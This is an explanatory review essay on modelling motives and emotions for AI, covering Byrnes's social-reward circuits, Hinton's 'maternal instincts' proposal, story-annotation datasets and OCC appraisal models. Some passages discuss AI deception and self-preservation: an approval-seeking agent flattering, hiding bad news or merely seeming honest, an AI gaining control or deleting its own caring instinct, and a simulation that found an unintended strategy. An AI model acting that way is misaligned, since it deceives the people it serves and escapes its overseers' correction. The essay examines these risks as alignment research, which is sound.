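Some rewards are easy to write, such as one point for winning a chess game. It is much harder to write a rule that rewards Heinz when his wife recovers, because his genes were fixed before he had any concept of a wife, an illness or a cure. Whatever he later learns about them exists in his cortex as unlabelled patterns of activity. One of these patterns represents the news that his wife is better, but no gene could have specified in advance which one. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

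Fear of spiders illustrates Byrnes's solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The brainstem has a crude detector for small skittering shapes. When the detector fires, it makes the person jumpy and pulls their attention to the shape. A predictor, which Byrnes places mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learns which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany that reaction. Afterwards the predictor can set off the reaction without the detector, for instance when someone tells the person there is a spider behind them. Without the shift of attention, a person who was daydreaming about a concert when the detector fired would learn to be afraid of concerts.

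People have similar detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, and Byrnes thinks these switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". But no detector can sense another person's pain. He suggests that a predictor first learns from one's own body which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and displeasure. When the person signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, and the patterns for feelings shift to fit the other person. The predictor responds to these patterns as usual, but because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the result as the other person's feeling.

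Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about this way of reading feelings, and much less sure about the social circuits he builds on it. A revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still describes the answer as a sketch. Animal behaviour gives it limited support. In a 2014 experiment, rats released only the trapped rats they were friendly towards, but Byrnes concedes that the rescuers might simply have found a happy squeak rewarding.

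### Finding a word without labels

*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) tests a different solution on a small scale. It begins with the example of a beaver raised in a house since infancy. The beaver built a "dam" out of household objects, though nobody had taught it to and the house had no branches or mud. The paper asks how a designer could build a response to a concept into a neural network before knowing what the network's inputs will look like.

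Their network had to detect the word "fnord". It received about two million images of handwritten letters, one for each letter of a long text from English Wikipedia, with the pixels of each image in a scrambled order. The images had no labels, and the network had no information about whether any two showed the same letter. The only information built into it was a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14 per cent of the time.

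The network looks at an image and gives a probability to each of the 26 letters. The table then turns these into a prediction about the next image:

probability that the next letter is y = sum, over every letter x, of (probability that this letter is x × how often y follows x)

If the network reads an image as *t* with certainty, the predicted chance that the next letter is *h* is 14 per cent. Training adjusts the network so that its reading of the next image agrees with the prediction, and penalises it for giving every image the same reading. Matching the images to the right letters is the best way to meet both requirements across the whole text. Letter frequencies alone would not be enough, because *h* and *l* are almost equally common.

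A fixed detector then checks whether five images in a row are probably *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d*. The test used 10,000 examples of *fnord* and 10,000 other sequences, all made from images not used to train the network. The detector was right 99.88 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs instead of handwriting, such as apples for *a* and beds for *f*, accuracy was 85.49 per cent. Versions that used only letter frequencies scored between 47 and 69 per cent. The method did almost as well on 2,000 other strings, some of which never occurred in the training text.

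The experiment shows that a designer can refer to a concept through its relations to other concepts, without knowing how the learner will represent any of them. The result is still far from a social drive. Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 networks and kept the one that best fitted the table. The table and the text both came from Wikipedia, and a similar table for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries. The network also takes no actions. Pickett and colleagues suggest attaching a reward to the detector but have not tried it.

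Byrnes avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that the designer knows what the sensors are. A robot's designer knows the format of its camera images and can give it an ordinary face detector, but would still have to find out which of the robot's learned patterns represent human feelings.

### Sympathy

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit produces both compassion and spite. He gives no equation, but while the person signal is on, his description amounts to this:

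social reward = the other person's apparent pleasure × friend-or-enemy value × arousal

Apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to be suffering. The friend-or-enemy value is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and arousal reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Heinz sees his wife in pain (−0.8), regards her as a friend (+1) and is highly aroused (0.9). His reward is the product of these values, −0.72, which is a strong punishment. For a stranger who matters little to him, with an arousal of 0.1, the reward would be −0.08. If he saw the druggist in the same pain and regarded him as an enemy (−0.5), with arousal again at 0.9, he would enjoy the sight, with a reward of +0.36.

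In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

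The sympathy reward responds to the belief that a friend, or someone you admire, is happy or suffering. The predictors can trigger it from a thought, even when the friend is absent. The reward reinforces whatever makes the friend feel better, and Byrnes thinks it also helps explain why a principle such as preventing suffering seems right to people who consider it.

However, the reward depends on how the other person seems to be doing, so a person can also escape the punishment by not noticing the suffering. McDougall's priest and Levite did this when they passed the wounded man. Byrnes adds that people can see the sufferer as an object, an enemy or someone unimportant, or decide that they are really fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all, and suggests that part of the reason is the wish to be someone others would admire.

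Sympathy can also attach to the wrong things. A child may worry about a teddy bear, and Byrnes gives the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of the chatbot LaMDA as another example. Even when sympathy has the right object, it motivates people to make others feel good more than to respect what they want for themselves. For example, it gives some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would never do this, which Byrnes attributes to the approval reward.

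### Approval

He thinks the compassion circuit can produce the desire for approval without a separate circuit. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or calls out to you, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. If they look pleased, you get a reward, so you learn to want people to be pleased with you.

*Social drives 2* (2025) traces a great deal of behaviour to this reward, which makes people want to help, get credit for helping, avoid blame, be admired and follow the norms of those they admire. Imagining someone's approval produces a weaker version of the reward, and Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without realising. He thinks pride comes from this imagined approval. The reward also affects which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire reading will treat the wish to read as part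 of who they are and the wish to go for a walk as a distraction, and would keep the wish to read if they could choose between them.

An agent that wants approval can get it by flattery, by hiding bad news or by taking credit for other people's work. The reward is also the same whatever the admired people value, whether that is honesty or a style of clothing. Byrnes thinks people feel some reluctance to break a norm even when they are sure nobody will find out, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody did. This reluctance might well fade in an agent so capable that people hardly ever catch it.

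One reader objected that approval cannot explain why people began to punish norm-breakers, since punishment wins approval only where others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at those who make their lives worse, and onlookers then learn to read that anger as a sign of what the angry person cares about. McDougall also derived moral indignation from anger at an obstacle. This answer complicates Byrnes's preference for leaving the enemy half of the circuit out of a machine, but he argues that a machine without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

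The theory's breadth is attractive, but it also makes it hard to think of everyday behaviour that would count against the theory. For example, Byrnes attributes both conformity and rebellion to the approval reward, because rebels want the approval of other rebels. The theory's predictions about the brain are easier to test. Byrnes predicts that the hypothalamus or brainstem contains cells for the person signal and for friend and enemy. He suggests looking for the person-signal cells by tracing the connections that lead out of the brain's face detector. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the friend and enemy cells.

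### Byrnes's own assessment

In 2026, Byrnes considered what would happen if someone gave these rewards to a powerful AI. He concluded that sympathy alone would be disastrous, because an agent that cared only about pleasure might keep everyone on a heroin drip. Approval should restrain sympathy, as it does in people. He reasoned that there must be some strength at which sympathy matters without overriding everything else, but he did not know what it was. He also warned against assuming that the human drives would have their usual effects in a machine, which would not grow up in a human body and culture or at human speed. Leaving out spite could also cause trouble, because an agent that has never felt an emotion may be unable to recognise it in others.

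Byrnes is particularly worried that an agent rewarded by real people's approval would learn to seem honest, which is easier than learning to be honest. He would therefore add an innate dislike of being confused. The agent would then enjoy working things out and come to admire people who do the same. The approval reward would in turn make it proud of its own honesty. He compares this to a man who loves the taste of wine, comes to admire wine experts and ends up proud of being one. The agent would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, even when they did not want to hear it. Byrnes acknowledges that he is describing his own temperament.

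He prefers this plan to every alternative he knows of, but he expects it to fail. He has no complete design for the rewards, and he lacks the detailed model of human emotions that would help to build one. People might also ignore the agent's advice even if it were right.

Designers could try to avoid the problem by not writing a reward. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a bacterium whose simple controllers each had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. No controller received a reward for approaching food, but the population came to spend more time near it. In the first of three simulated worlds, it did so by constantly pushing backward, without using any of the senses it had for steering. Shkolnikov had not intended this and redesigned the next world to rule it out. Selection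 had favoured whatever kept the controllers alive, so leaving the reward unwritten did not give the designer more control over the result.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made a better-known but much less detailed proposal. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he urged technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts". He expects any capable agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and he thinks people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent system submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, he admitted that it was unclear how to build such an instinct.

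He has developed the idea in several talks since. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports that in March 2026 he argued that kindness does not follow from intelligence and that developers must cultivate it from the start. He compared this to bringing up a child, and asked whether anyone would teach their child to read from the diaries of serial killers. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he told a conference in Toronto that companies should stop thinking of AI as an assistant and make it care more about people than about itself. He said that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

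Hinton's two versions are hard to reconcile. In the first, people are the babies and the AI already has the instinct. In the March version, people are the parents, and the AI learns kindness from the text they choose for it. A designer would pursue the first by writing a reward function and the second by selecting training data, and Hinton has not said how he would combine them.

In October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he answered the objection that a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code and delete the instinct. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

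The answer works only if the mother cares about the baby. If she merely wants the crying to stop bothering her, deleting the instinct would solve her problem. Byrnes's account of sympathy makes this a real danger, because the reward gives an agent a motive to stop noticing suffering, and an agent that can edit itself could do so thoroughly. His approval reward might help, because it makes people want to keep the traits they are proud of. Byrnes suspects that his plans would survive self-modification if they work at all, but says he has not thought about it carefully. Hinton's proposal does not specify a mechanism. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that the proposal remains theoretical and that nobody has a reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

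### The replies to Hinton

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. As TechCentral.ie summarises the argument, a machine can at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change.

The first half of this argument has little force against Byrnes. He uses the biology to work out what the circuit computes, and a program can do the same multiplication of three numbers without hormones. To rule out his version, one would have to show that the chemistry does something no reward signal could. The point about incentives is stronger, and it does not depend on whether the caring is real. Byrnes has the same worry when he asks whether an agent would keep following norms once nobody could catch it. Human parents also sometimes fail their children when circumstances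 change, so the right chemistry does not guarantee continued care either.

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct, drawing on the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who criticises the idea that women are born ready to mother. If looking after a baby depends on several systems and much practice, Hinton has no single mechanism to copy. Byrnes's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because he starts from a more general circuit and expects much of the behaviour to be learned from experience. But he also claims that one circuit underlies compassion, status-seeking and norm-following, though he admits that there could as easily have been several. Evidence that these three behaviours have separate causes would count against his claim.

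Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted part of Hinton's idea. According to illuminem, he wanted simple hard-wired guardrails, such as submission to humans, empathy, and a rule against running people over. These guardrails still face the grounding problem. A designer can write a test for whether a car's sensors have detected a pedestrian, but "empathy" has to refer to something the system learns about other people's feelings.

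Critics have also accused Hinton of gender stereotyping, since he presents selfless care as something that comes naturally to mothers. The objection applies to his metaphor more than to his aim, which he could state in terms of any devoted carer. A column from the Association for Psychological Science refers to caregivers in general, and describes how they raise children who share their values but can also change or reject them. The possibility of rejection makes this model more demanding than Hinton's. The charge of stereotyping does not apply to Byrnes, whose circuit does not depend on motherhood or sex.

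TechCentral.ie argues that power is the more important division, because a small and privileged group builds AI and would keep building its own outlook into it even if half its members were women. This objection applies to Byrnes's plan, because the people who write the reward function decide whose approval the agent finds rewarding.

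## Needs, motives and emotions as labels for commonsense stories

Researchers have also used Steven Reiss's list of motives, one of the sources of CLARION's drives, to help machines recognise what other people want, starting with characters in stories, rather than to give machines motives of their own. In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) paid people to read thousands of five-sentence stories about everyday life and label what each character wanted and felt at each line. They called the resulting dataset Story Commonsense.

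### Three theories on one form

Two of the theories behind the labels concern motives. In 1943, Abraham Maslow proposed that human needs fall into five ordered groups: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which means becoming what one is capable of being. He thought a need generally dominates someone's behaviour only once the needs below it are largely satisfied, so a starving person thinks about little except food. In 2004, Reiss listed sixteen basic desires without ranking them. He was more interested in how people differ, for example in how strongly they crave status.

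The labels for feelings come from Robert Plutchik, who argued in 1980 that there are eight basic emotions, each an adaptation to a problem that animals and people repeatedly face. He drew them as a wheel with opposites facing each other: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation. Other emotions are blends of these eight, or stronger or weaker forms of them, such as annoyance, which is mild anger.

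Rashkin and colleagues worried that a long list of abstract motives would overwhelm annotators, so they grouped Reiss's motives under Maslow's needs. The last column below shows how often annotators chose each need on the lines where they saw a motive, and they could choose more than one.

| Need | Motives under it | Chosen on |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Food, rest | 13% of lines |
| Stability (Maslow's safety) | Health, savings, order, safety | 30% |
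| Love and belonging | Romance, belonging, family, social contact | 30% |
| Esteem | Competition, honour, approval, power, status | 22% |
| Spiritual growth (Maslow's self-actualisation) | Curiosity, serenity, idealism, independence | 17% |

Neither psychologist proposed this arrangement. It drops vengeance and physical exercise from Reiss's sixteen motives and adds belonging, competition, health, rest and serenity, which makes nineteen. A reader labelling a character who gets even with a neighbour therefore has to choose something like power or competition.

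The readers were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each did one part of the job. Some listed the characters. Others marked the lines where a character did something on purpose and the lines where a character would have a feeling about what happened; each mark needed at least two votes out of four. Three more workers then explained each deliberate act in their own words and chose the needs and motives that fitted best. Three also described each feeling in their own words and rated how closely it matched each of Plutchik's eight emotions.

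### Jervis and the cousin

One of the stories is about a man called Jervis. In the first line he has been single for a long time. The scheme allows motives only for deliberate acts, and being single is a state, so the motive boxes should stay empty even though most readers will already suppose he is lonely. In the second line he wants a girlfriend. That is a plain statement of motive, but he still hasn't done anything, so the boxes should stay empty here too.

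In the third line, Jervis meets a nice girl at the grocery store. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) reproduce his labels at this point in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*. The workers wrote that he wanted "to be loved" and "companionship", and chose the need for love and the motives of romance and social contact. For his feelings they wrote *shocked*, *excited*, *hope*, *shy*, *fine* and *wanted*, and the corresponding labels are joy, surprise, anticipation, trust and fear. Jervis therefore has five of the eight basic emotions at once, partly because the list combines answers from several workers who imagined him differently, and partly because a shy man could plausibly feel all five in this situation.

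The motive is a little odd, since people usually meet at a grocery store by chance. The workers seem to have carried it over from the second line, as a good reader would.

Another story shows how the scheme treats a character whom a line does not mention. The narrator takes in a cousin who has nowhere to go. The cousin is a slob, and the narrator is about to throw him out but puts off the eviction when the cousin cooks a huge breakfast. The line about the cousin's habits does not mention the narrator, but a worker wrote that the narrator would feel annoyed, and chose sadness, disgust and anger. Because a label needed only two votes, some mistakes were also accepted. For example, workers marked the cousin as acting deliberately on the line where the narrator is about to evict him, although only the narrator acts there.

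### How far the readers agreed

The dataset covers 15,000 stories and about 150,000 character-line pairs. The workers found a motive in 56,000 of these pairs and a feeling in 105,000. Choosing labels from the theories cost about $4 a story, compared with $1 for plain-word descriptions, so only 5,000 stories have the labels and the other 10,000 have only descriptions.

Two workers agreed on whether a given motive of Reiss's applied to a line 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for Maslow's needs and about 70 per cent for Plutchik's emotions. The 91 per cent is weak evidence that workers could identify the motives, because most of the nineteen are rare and much of the agreement is that a motive does not apply. If two people each ticked a box at random on 5 per cent of lines, they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for this, is 1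 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.24 for Reiss and about 0.3 for the other two theories. Klaus Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. Rashkin and colleagues reply that rare labels lower alpha, and that alpha treats confusing joy with trust as no better than confusing joy with anger.

They also measured which labels two workers tended to choose for the same line, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means the labels always go together. Food scored 0.67 with itself and romance 0.65, so readers recognise hunger and courtship fairly consistently. Belonging scored only 0.11 with itself and 0.10 with social contact, so the workers effectively could not tell these two apart.

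### The first scores

The main task for a neural network was to read a line, along with the earlier lines about the same character, and choose the labels that most workers had chosen. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows scores for a simple classifier that chose labels using only a worker's own explanation, such as "to have company", without reading the story.

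| Labels | Random guessing | Best network on the story | Classifier on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow | 13.0 | 35.2 | 64.8 |
| Reiss | 3.4 | 24.5 | 48.6 |
| Plutchik | 17.2 | 30.3 | 53.4 |

These results come from small networks that predate large language models and are now of historical interest, but some details still matter. The networks did better when they were given the earlier lines of the story. Without those lines, one network predicted the same feelings for a man whose flight was cancelled, his wife and the pilot. With them, it predicted sadness for the couple and no emotion for the pilot. Training first on the plain-word descriptions also improved results on all three sets of labels. The last column suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the labels, because the classifier often missed the right label even when it was given a person's explanation of the motive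 in English.

### Free text, and links between the labels

Event2Mind, a dataset released the same year by some of the same researchers, did not use the theories. According to Storks and colleagues, it has about 57,000 descriptions of intentions and reactions for some 25,000 events. For an event in which one person starts to yell at another, the workers wrote that the person yelling wants to vent frustration or get the other's full attention, and feels mad or annoyed, while the other person feels shocked or humiliated. Nothing on Maslow's list corresponds to wanting someone's full attention, so these descriptions keep detail that the labels would lose.

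Free text is much harder to score, however. Rashkin and colleagues had networks write explanations of motives and measured how close the wording came to a worker's. The best network scored 58.8, while an explanation picked at random from the dataset scored 56.0. With a short list of labels, it is at least clear whether the network was right.

Some later systems used both formats. *CHARET* (Carvalho, Campos and colleagues, 2021) tracked emotions in Story Commonsense with a language model trained on free-text inferences about everyday events. In one story, Tom waits so long for a coffee that it is cold when he gets it. He complains, and the staff apologise and give him another. For each line, the program works out who acts and who is acted on, then uses the model to infer how each of them would react. It also carries the effect of each line forward to the next. To turn the reactions into Plutchik's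 labels, it uses the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, so that the probability of "happy" counts towards joy. Carvalho and colleagues admit that the choice of words is ad hoc, but their program still did better than systems that did not track who did what to whom.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *COMMA*, focused more on how the labels relate to each other. They proposed that a motive and a person's earlier actions lead to the next action, and that the emotion depends on whether the action satisfies the motive. For example, someone who wants to eat is happy after a meal and sad if every restaurant is shut. They took 13,568 examples from Story Commonsense that had both a motive and an emotion. They then trained models to infer the emotion from the motive and the actions, to infer the motive from the emotion and the actions, and to write the next action. Their models beat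 the alternatives tested on all three tasks, though only slightly on motives.

That is some evidence that the labels carry information about one another. It is much weaker evidence that motives cause actions and emotions in the way the scheme proposes, because readers supplied all the labels after reading the same few sentences. A reader who believes that people are happy when they get what they want will label stories that way. Xie and colleagues also had their models pick the single most plausible emotion, which would prevent them from labelling Jervis as both pleased and frightened.

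### Motives in pictures

More recently, *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 picture stories, from social-media photographs to film scenes, with 16,092 questions about why a character does something. A model sees each story only up to the moment in question and has to revise its interpretation as more pictures appear. In one story, a woman called Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone, and curiosity is a reasonable guess. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photograph, and the better answer is that she misses the people in it.

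Half of the questions use an eight-level version of Maslow's needs and half use Reiss's sixteen desires. In some, the model chooses among the theory's own categories, while in the others, the practical questions, it chooses among motives written for the particular scene. A question can have several right answers, and an exact match means choosing all of them and no others. The table shows the best exact-match score among the eight models on each kind of question, beside the score of three graduate students who had not helped set the answers.

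| Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow, theory's categories | 47.5% | 70.6% |
| Maslow, practical | 52.9% | 78.6% |
| Reiss, theory's categories | 38.3% | 60.7% |
| Reiss, practical | 30.7% | 63.9% |

The models did best on eating, safety and romance, which one picture can often show, and worst on motives such as status and independence. Most of the stronger models also assigned too many motives to a scene. Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash, for example, added nearly three wrong motives for every right one they missed. Without the pictures, Gemini's exact matches fell from 35.7 to 13.6 per cent, although it still got many answers partly right.

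All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Grok and Gemini were also used to build the test, which may have affected their results.

Chung and colleagues emphasise that no model answered every question correctly in more than 0.8 per cent of the stories, and they take this as a sign that models cannot follow a motive through a whole narrative. But the figure mostly reflects how strict the measure is. A story has about sixteen questions on average, and if the graduate students' mistakes fell at random, they would get a perfect score on an average story only about once in 500 attempts. The gap in the table is better evidence that the models were behind.

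The people who set the answers agreed far more closely than the crowd workers of 2018, with a chance-corrected agreement score between 0.75 and 0.81. They were three graduate students. A researcher with a background in psychology taught them the categories, and they received corrections after their first hundred answers. People can evidently learn to apply the lists consistently, but the earlier dataset suggests that untrained readers often don't see the same motives.

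### What a checklist leaves out

If a worker labelled the Heinz story, Heinz's motive would probably be love, with family or romance beneath it. If he had stolen the drug to resell it, the label would be stability, with savings beneath it. The scheme therefore captures the difference that matters most to a moral judgement. It does not record whom he loves, what he believes about the drug, or that he asked the druggist first. A mother who wants to spend an afternoon with her son gets the same love label as a man who breaks into a shop. Labelling the druggist as angry likewise omits the appraisal variables, such as whose fault the loss was, that could explain his anger. The labels also don't record whether the theft was acceptable, a kind of judgement that other datasets, such as Social-Chem-101, collect.

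The evidence for Maslow's ordering of needs has been weak for decades. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little support for it. In 2011 Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed surveys from 123 countries and found that people do tend to satisfy basic needs first, but that good relationships and respect go with a happier life even where basic needs are unmet. Heinz's willingness to risk prison for his wife's sake is therefore not very unusual.

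Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that faces are unreliable guides to emotion, and she also denies that the basic emotions are categories that exist in nature. In her view, anger has no expression, bodily pattern or brain circuit of its own. People scowl in only about 30 per cent of cases when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating. An angry person's heart may speed up or slow down. She thinks the brain uses concepts learned from a particular culture to interpret bodily sensations, which are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. Her opponents point out that computers can use brain scans to distinguish emotions at better than chance. She replies that the patterns the computers find are statistical summaries, which no single case of anger needs to match.

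The crowd workers' answers fit her view reasonably well. The workers rarely confused pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones, but they did not clearly separate the emotions within each group. When one worker rated trust highly, the other's answer was almost as closely associated with joy (between 0.10 and 0.12) as with trust (0.13). Hasty work, or stories too short to make the emotion clear, could have produced the same result.

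Still, a set of labels may be useful without being a true theory, and this is largely the case for Story Commonsense. The dataset concerns naive psychology, or what ordinary readers suppose about a character. If readers agree that Jervis wants love, a network that predicts "love" has learned something about readers, even where Maslow was wrong. The labels do not depend on his ordering of needs either, since an annotator can choose esteem for a character who is still hungry. Barrett's theory even helps to explain why labelling emotions works as well as it does, because people who grew up with the same concepts will tend to apply them alike. For the same reason, labels from English-speaking workers may transfer badly to readers elsewhere.

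The reply is weaker for labels such as belonging, which the readers could not agree on. It also fails if a program relies on the part of the theory that is wrong. For example, a program that used Maslow's ordering to predict behaviour would wrongly predict that Heinz stays at home.

It also fails when someone applies the labels to real people. Jervis has no motive beyond what readers can find in the story, so their judgement is the best answer available. But observers can be wrong about the motives of a job applicant or a suspect, even when they all agree. Chung and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to infer people's motives in hiring, policing or surveillance.

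## Rules that derive emotions from events

A reader who labels the druggist as angry has already worked out that he lost something and that somebody is to blame. The OCC model sets out such steps so that a program can go from the event to the emotion. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, Ortony, Clore and Collins define each emotion by the judgement behind it, and reject bodily feelings, behaviour and facial expressions as ways of telling emotions apart.

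### Three kinds of judgement

In their scheme, a person judges an event by whether it helps or harms their goals, an action by whether it meets their standards, and an object by whether it suits their tastes. These judgements lead to one or more of 22 emotions, depending on further details such as whether the event has happened yet, whom it affects and who caused it.

| What the person judges | Favourable | Unfavourable |
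|---|---|---|
| An event that affects them | Joy | Distress |
| An event that may happen | Hope | Fear |
| The outcome of something they hoped for | Satisfaction | Disappointment |
| The outcome of something they feared | Relief | Fears-confirmed |
| Someone else's good fortune | Happy-for | Resentment |
| Someone else's misfortune | Gloating | Pity |
| Their own action | Pride | Shame |
| Someone else's action | Admiration | Reproach |
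| Their own action and its result | Gratification | Remorse |
| Someone else's action and its result | Gratitude | Anger |
| An object | Love | Hate |

Some of these words have technical meanings. Reproach is disapproval, even if unspoken, and love includes liking a food such as bananas. Anger requires both a bad event and a blameworthy action, so a door that jams through no one's fault causes only distress.

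The model also has a rule for how strong an emotion is:

potential = sum of (weight × variable), over the variables for that emotion

intensity = potential − threshold, or zero if the threshold is higher

The variables differ by emotion. In *A Formal Model of Emotions*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer base gratitude on how praiseworthy the action was and how unexpected and desirable the event was. Anger has the corresponding negative variables. Thresholds depend on mood, and a good mood raises them for all eleven negative emotions.

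OCC gives no weights or threshold values. Elliott and Siegle (1993), in *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States*, wrote that the effect of changing situations on intensity had been little explored. Fifteen years later, Steunebrink and his colleagues still left the calculation of potentials and thresholds to future work. They did propose a formula for how emotions fade, which OCC also lacks. The intensity stays high at first, drops to about half at a time the designer chooses, and reaches zero at twice that time.

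### A colleague takes the credit

Suppose you wrote a report, and a colleague presents it as his own at a meeting. The numbers in this example are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. You want recognition, so the event is undesirable (0.7). You think people should not claim other people's work, so his action is blameworthy (0.8). You half expected it of him (unexpectedness 0.5). Every threshold is 0.3.

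In a simple version, distress depends only on how undesirable the event is, and reproach only on how blameworthy the action is. The intensity of distress is then 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and that of reproach is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. Since you are displeased about the event and also disapprove of the action that caused it, the two combine into anger. With weights of 0.4 for undesirability, 0.4 for blame and 0.2 for unexpectedness, anger has a potential of 0.28 + 0.32 + 0.10, or 0.70, and an intensity of 0.4. If a good mood raised the thresholds to 0.75, distress and anger would vanish and reproach would fall to 0.05.

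The next table starts from the original case and changes the story step by step.

| Story | Event for you | Action | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes the credit | −0.7 | −0.8 | Distress 0.4, reproach 0.5, anger 0.4 |
| A software fault puts his name on it instead | −0.7 | None | Distress 0.4 |
| The same fault, but you had been hoping for praise | −0.7 | None | Disappointment |
| He takes the credit, but the report has a bad mistake in it and he gets the blame | +0.7 | −0.8 | Joy 0.4, reproach 0.5 |
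| He knew about the mistake and claimed the report to protect you | +0.7 | +0.8 | Joy 0.4, admiration 0.5, gratitude 0.4 |

The software fault shows why a program has to check the conditions for an emotion before calculating its intensity. Even with no blame, the weighted sum for anger is 0.38, above the threshold. Only the requirement that somebody did something blameworthy prevents the program from producing anger when nobody is to blame. Disappointment depends on what you hoped for before the meeting, so the program must store those expectations.

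### Where the standards come from

The example's only moral content is the 0.8 for blame. If you worked in an office where managers put their names on everything, and you accepted the custom, that number would be zero and you would be distressed but not angry. The arithmetic is equally valid in both offices, so it can't help you decide whether you ought to accept the custom.

Ortony and his colleagues deliberately leave the standards unspecified. Smith (2023), in *Start Your EM(otion En)gine*, a thesis on emotions for video-game characters, points out that this lets the model accommodate differences between people and cultures without redefining any emotion. It also means that the model is working correctly when it assigns pride to a gangster who has killed someone and considers the killing praiseworthy.

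A designer can derive standards from goals instead of listing them. Steunebrink and colleagues do this for gratification, the one emotion they work through in full. Their agent considers its own action praiseworthy if the action achieves part of a goal it had not achieved before. This is convenient in logic, but it means a burglar would consider breaking a lock praiseworthy if that brought him closer to his goal. Heinz could feel gratified by the break-in without considering the druggist's rights.

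### From emotions to plans

FAtiMA, an agent architecture that João Dias and Ana Paiva introduced in 2005, connects OCC to a planner. Its best-known use was in a program about school bullying, in which children watch a virtual victim and advise him. The designer writes rules that give the victim immediate reactions to events, such as distress at a shove. For goals that take longer to reach, the planner looks for steps towards them and estimates the chance that those steps will succeed. Hope is the importance of succeeding times the chance of success, and fear is the importance of failing times the chance of failure. If stopping the bully has an importance of 10 to the victim, and he thinks hitting back has a one in five chance of working, his hope is 2 and his fear is 8. The agent attends to the goal with the strongest emotion. It can also cope by giving up on a plan or caring less about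 the goal.

Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019), in *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, tested a simpler agent, Aria, on 117 people. Each person played 25 rounds of a coin game with her. In every round, both players secretly chose either to give the other two coins or to take one for themselves. If one gave and the other took, the taker got three coins and the giver got none. The person also picked an emoji to show how they felt.

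Aria feels joy if she receives two coins or more and distress otherwise. She is generally proud of giving and ashamed of taking. If the other player takes, she feels reproach, unless they show regret, in which case she becomes hopeful about the next round instead. Coping rules then determine her next move from her emotions. For example, she begins the game hopeful, so she gives.

People rated this Aria as more human than versions with random emotions or none, and those who found her more human enjoyed the game more and cooperated more. The result concerns how people perceived her, which is what most designers of such agents care about. *Teachable Agent* (2015), for example, used OCC for a virtual pupil that children teach, because children were expected to take more trouble over a pupil with feelings. Other designers have used appraisal to choose between options in moral dilemmas. But Aria's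 only moral rule is that giving is good and taking is bad, and her designers could write it down because the game has only four outcomes and a row of emojis.

### Emotions as points in a space

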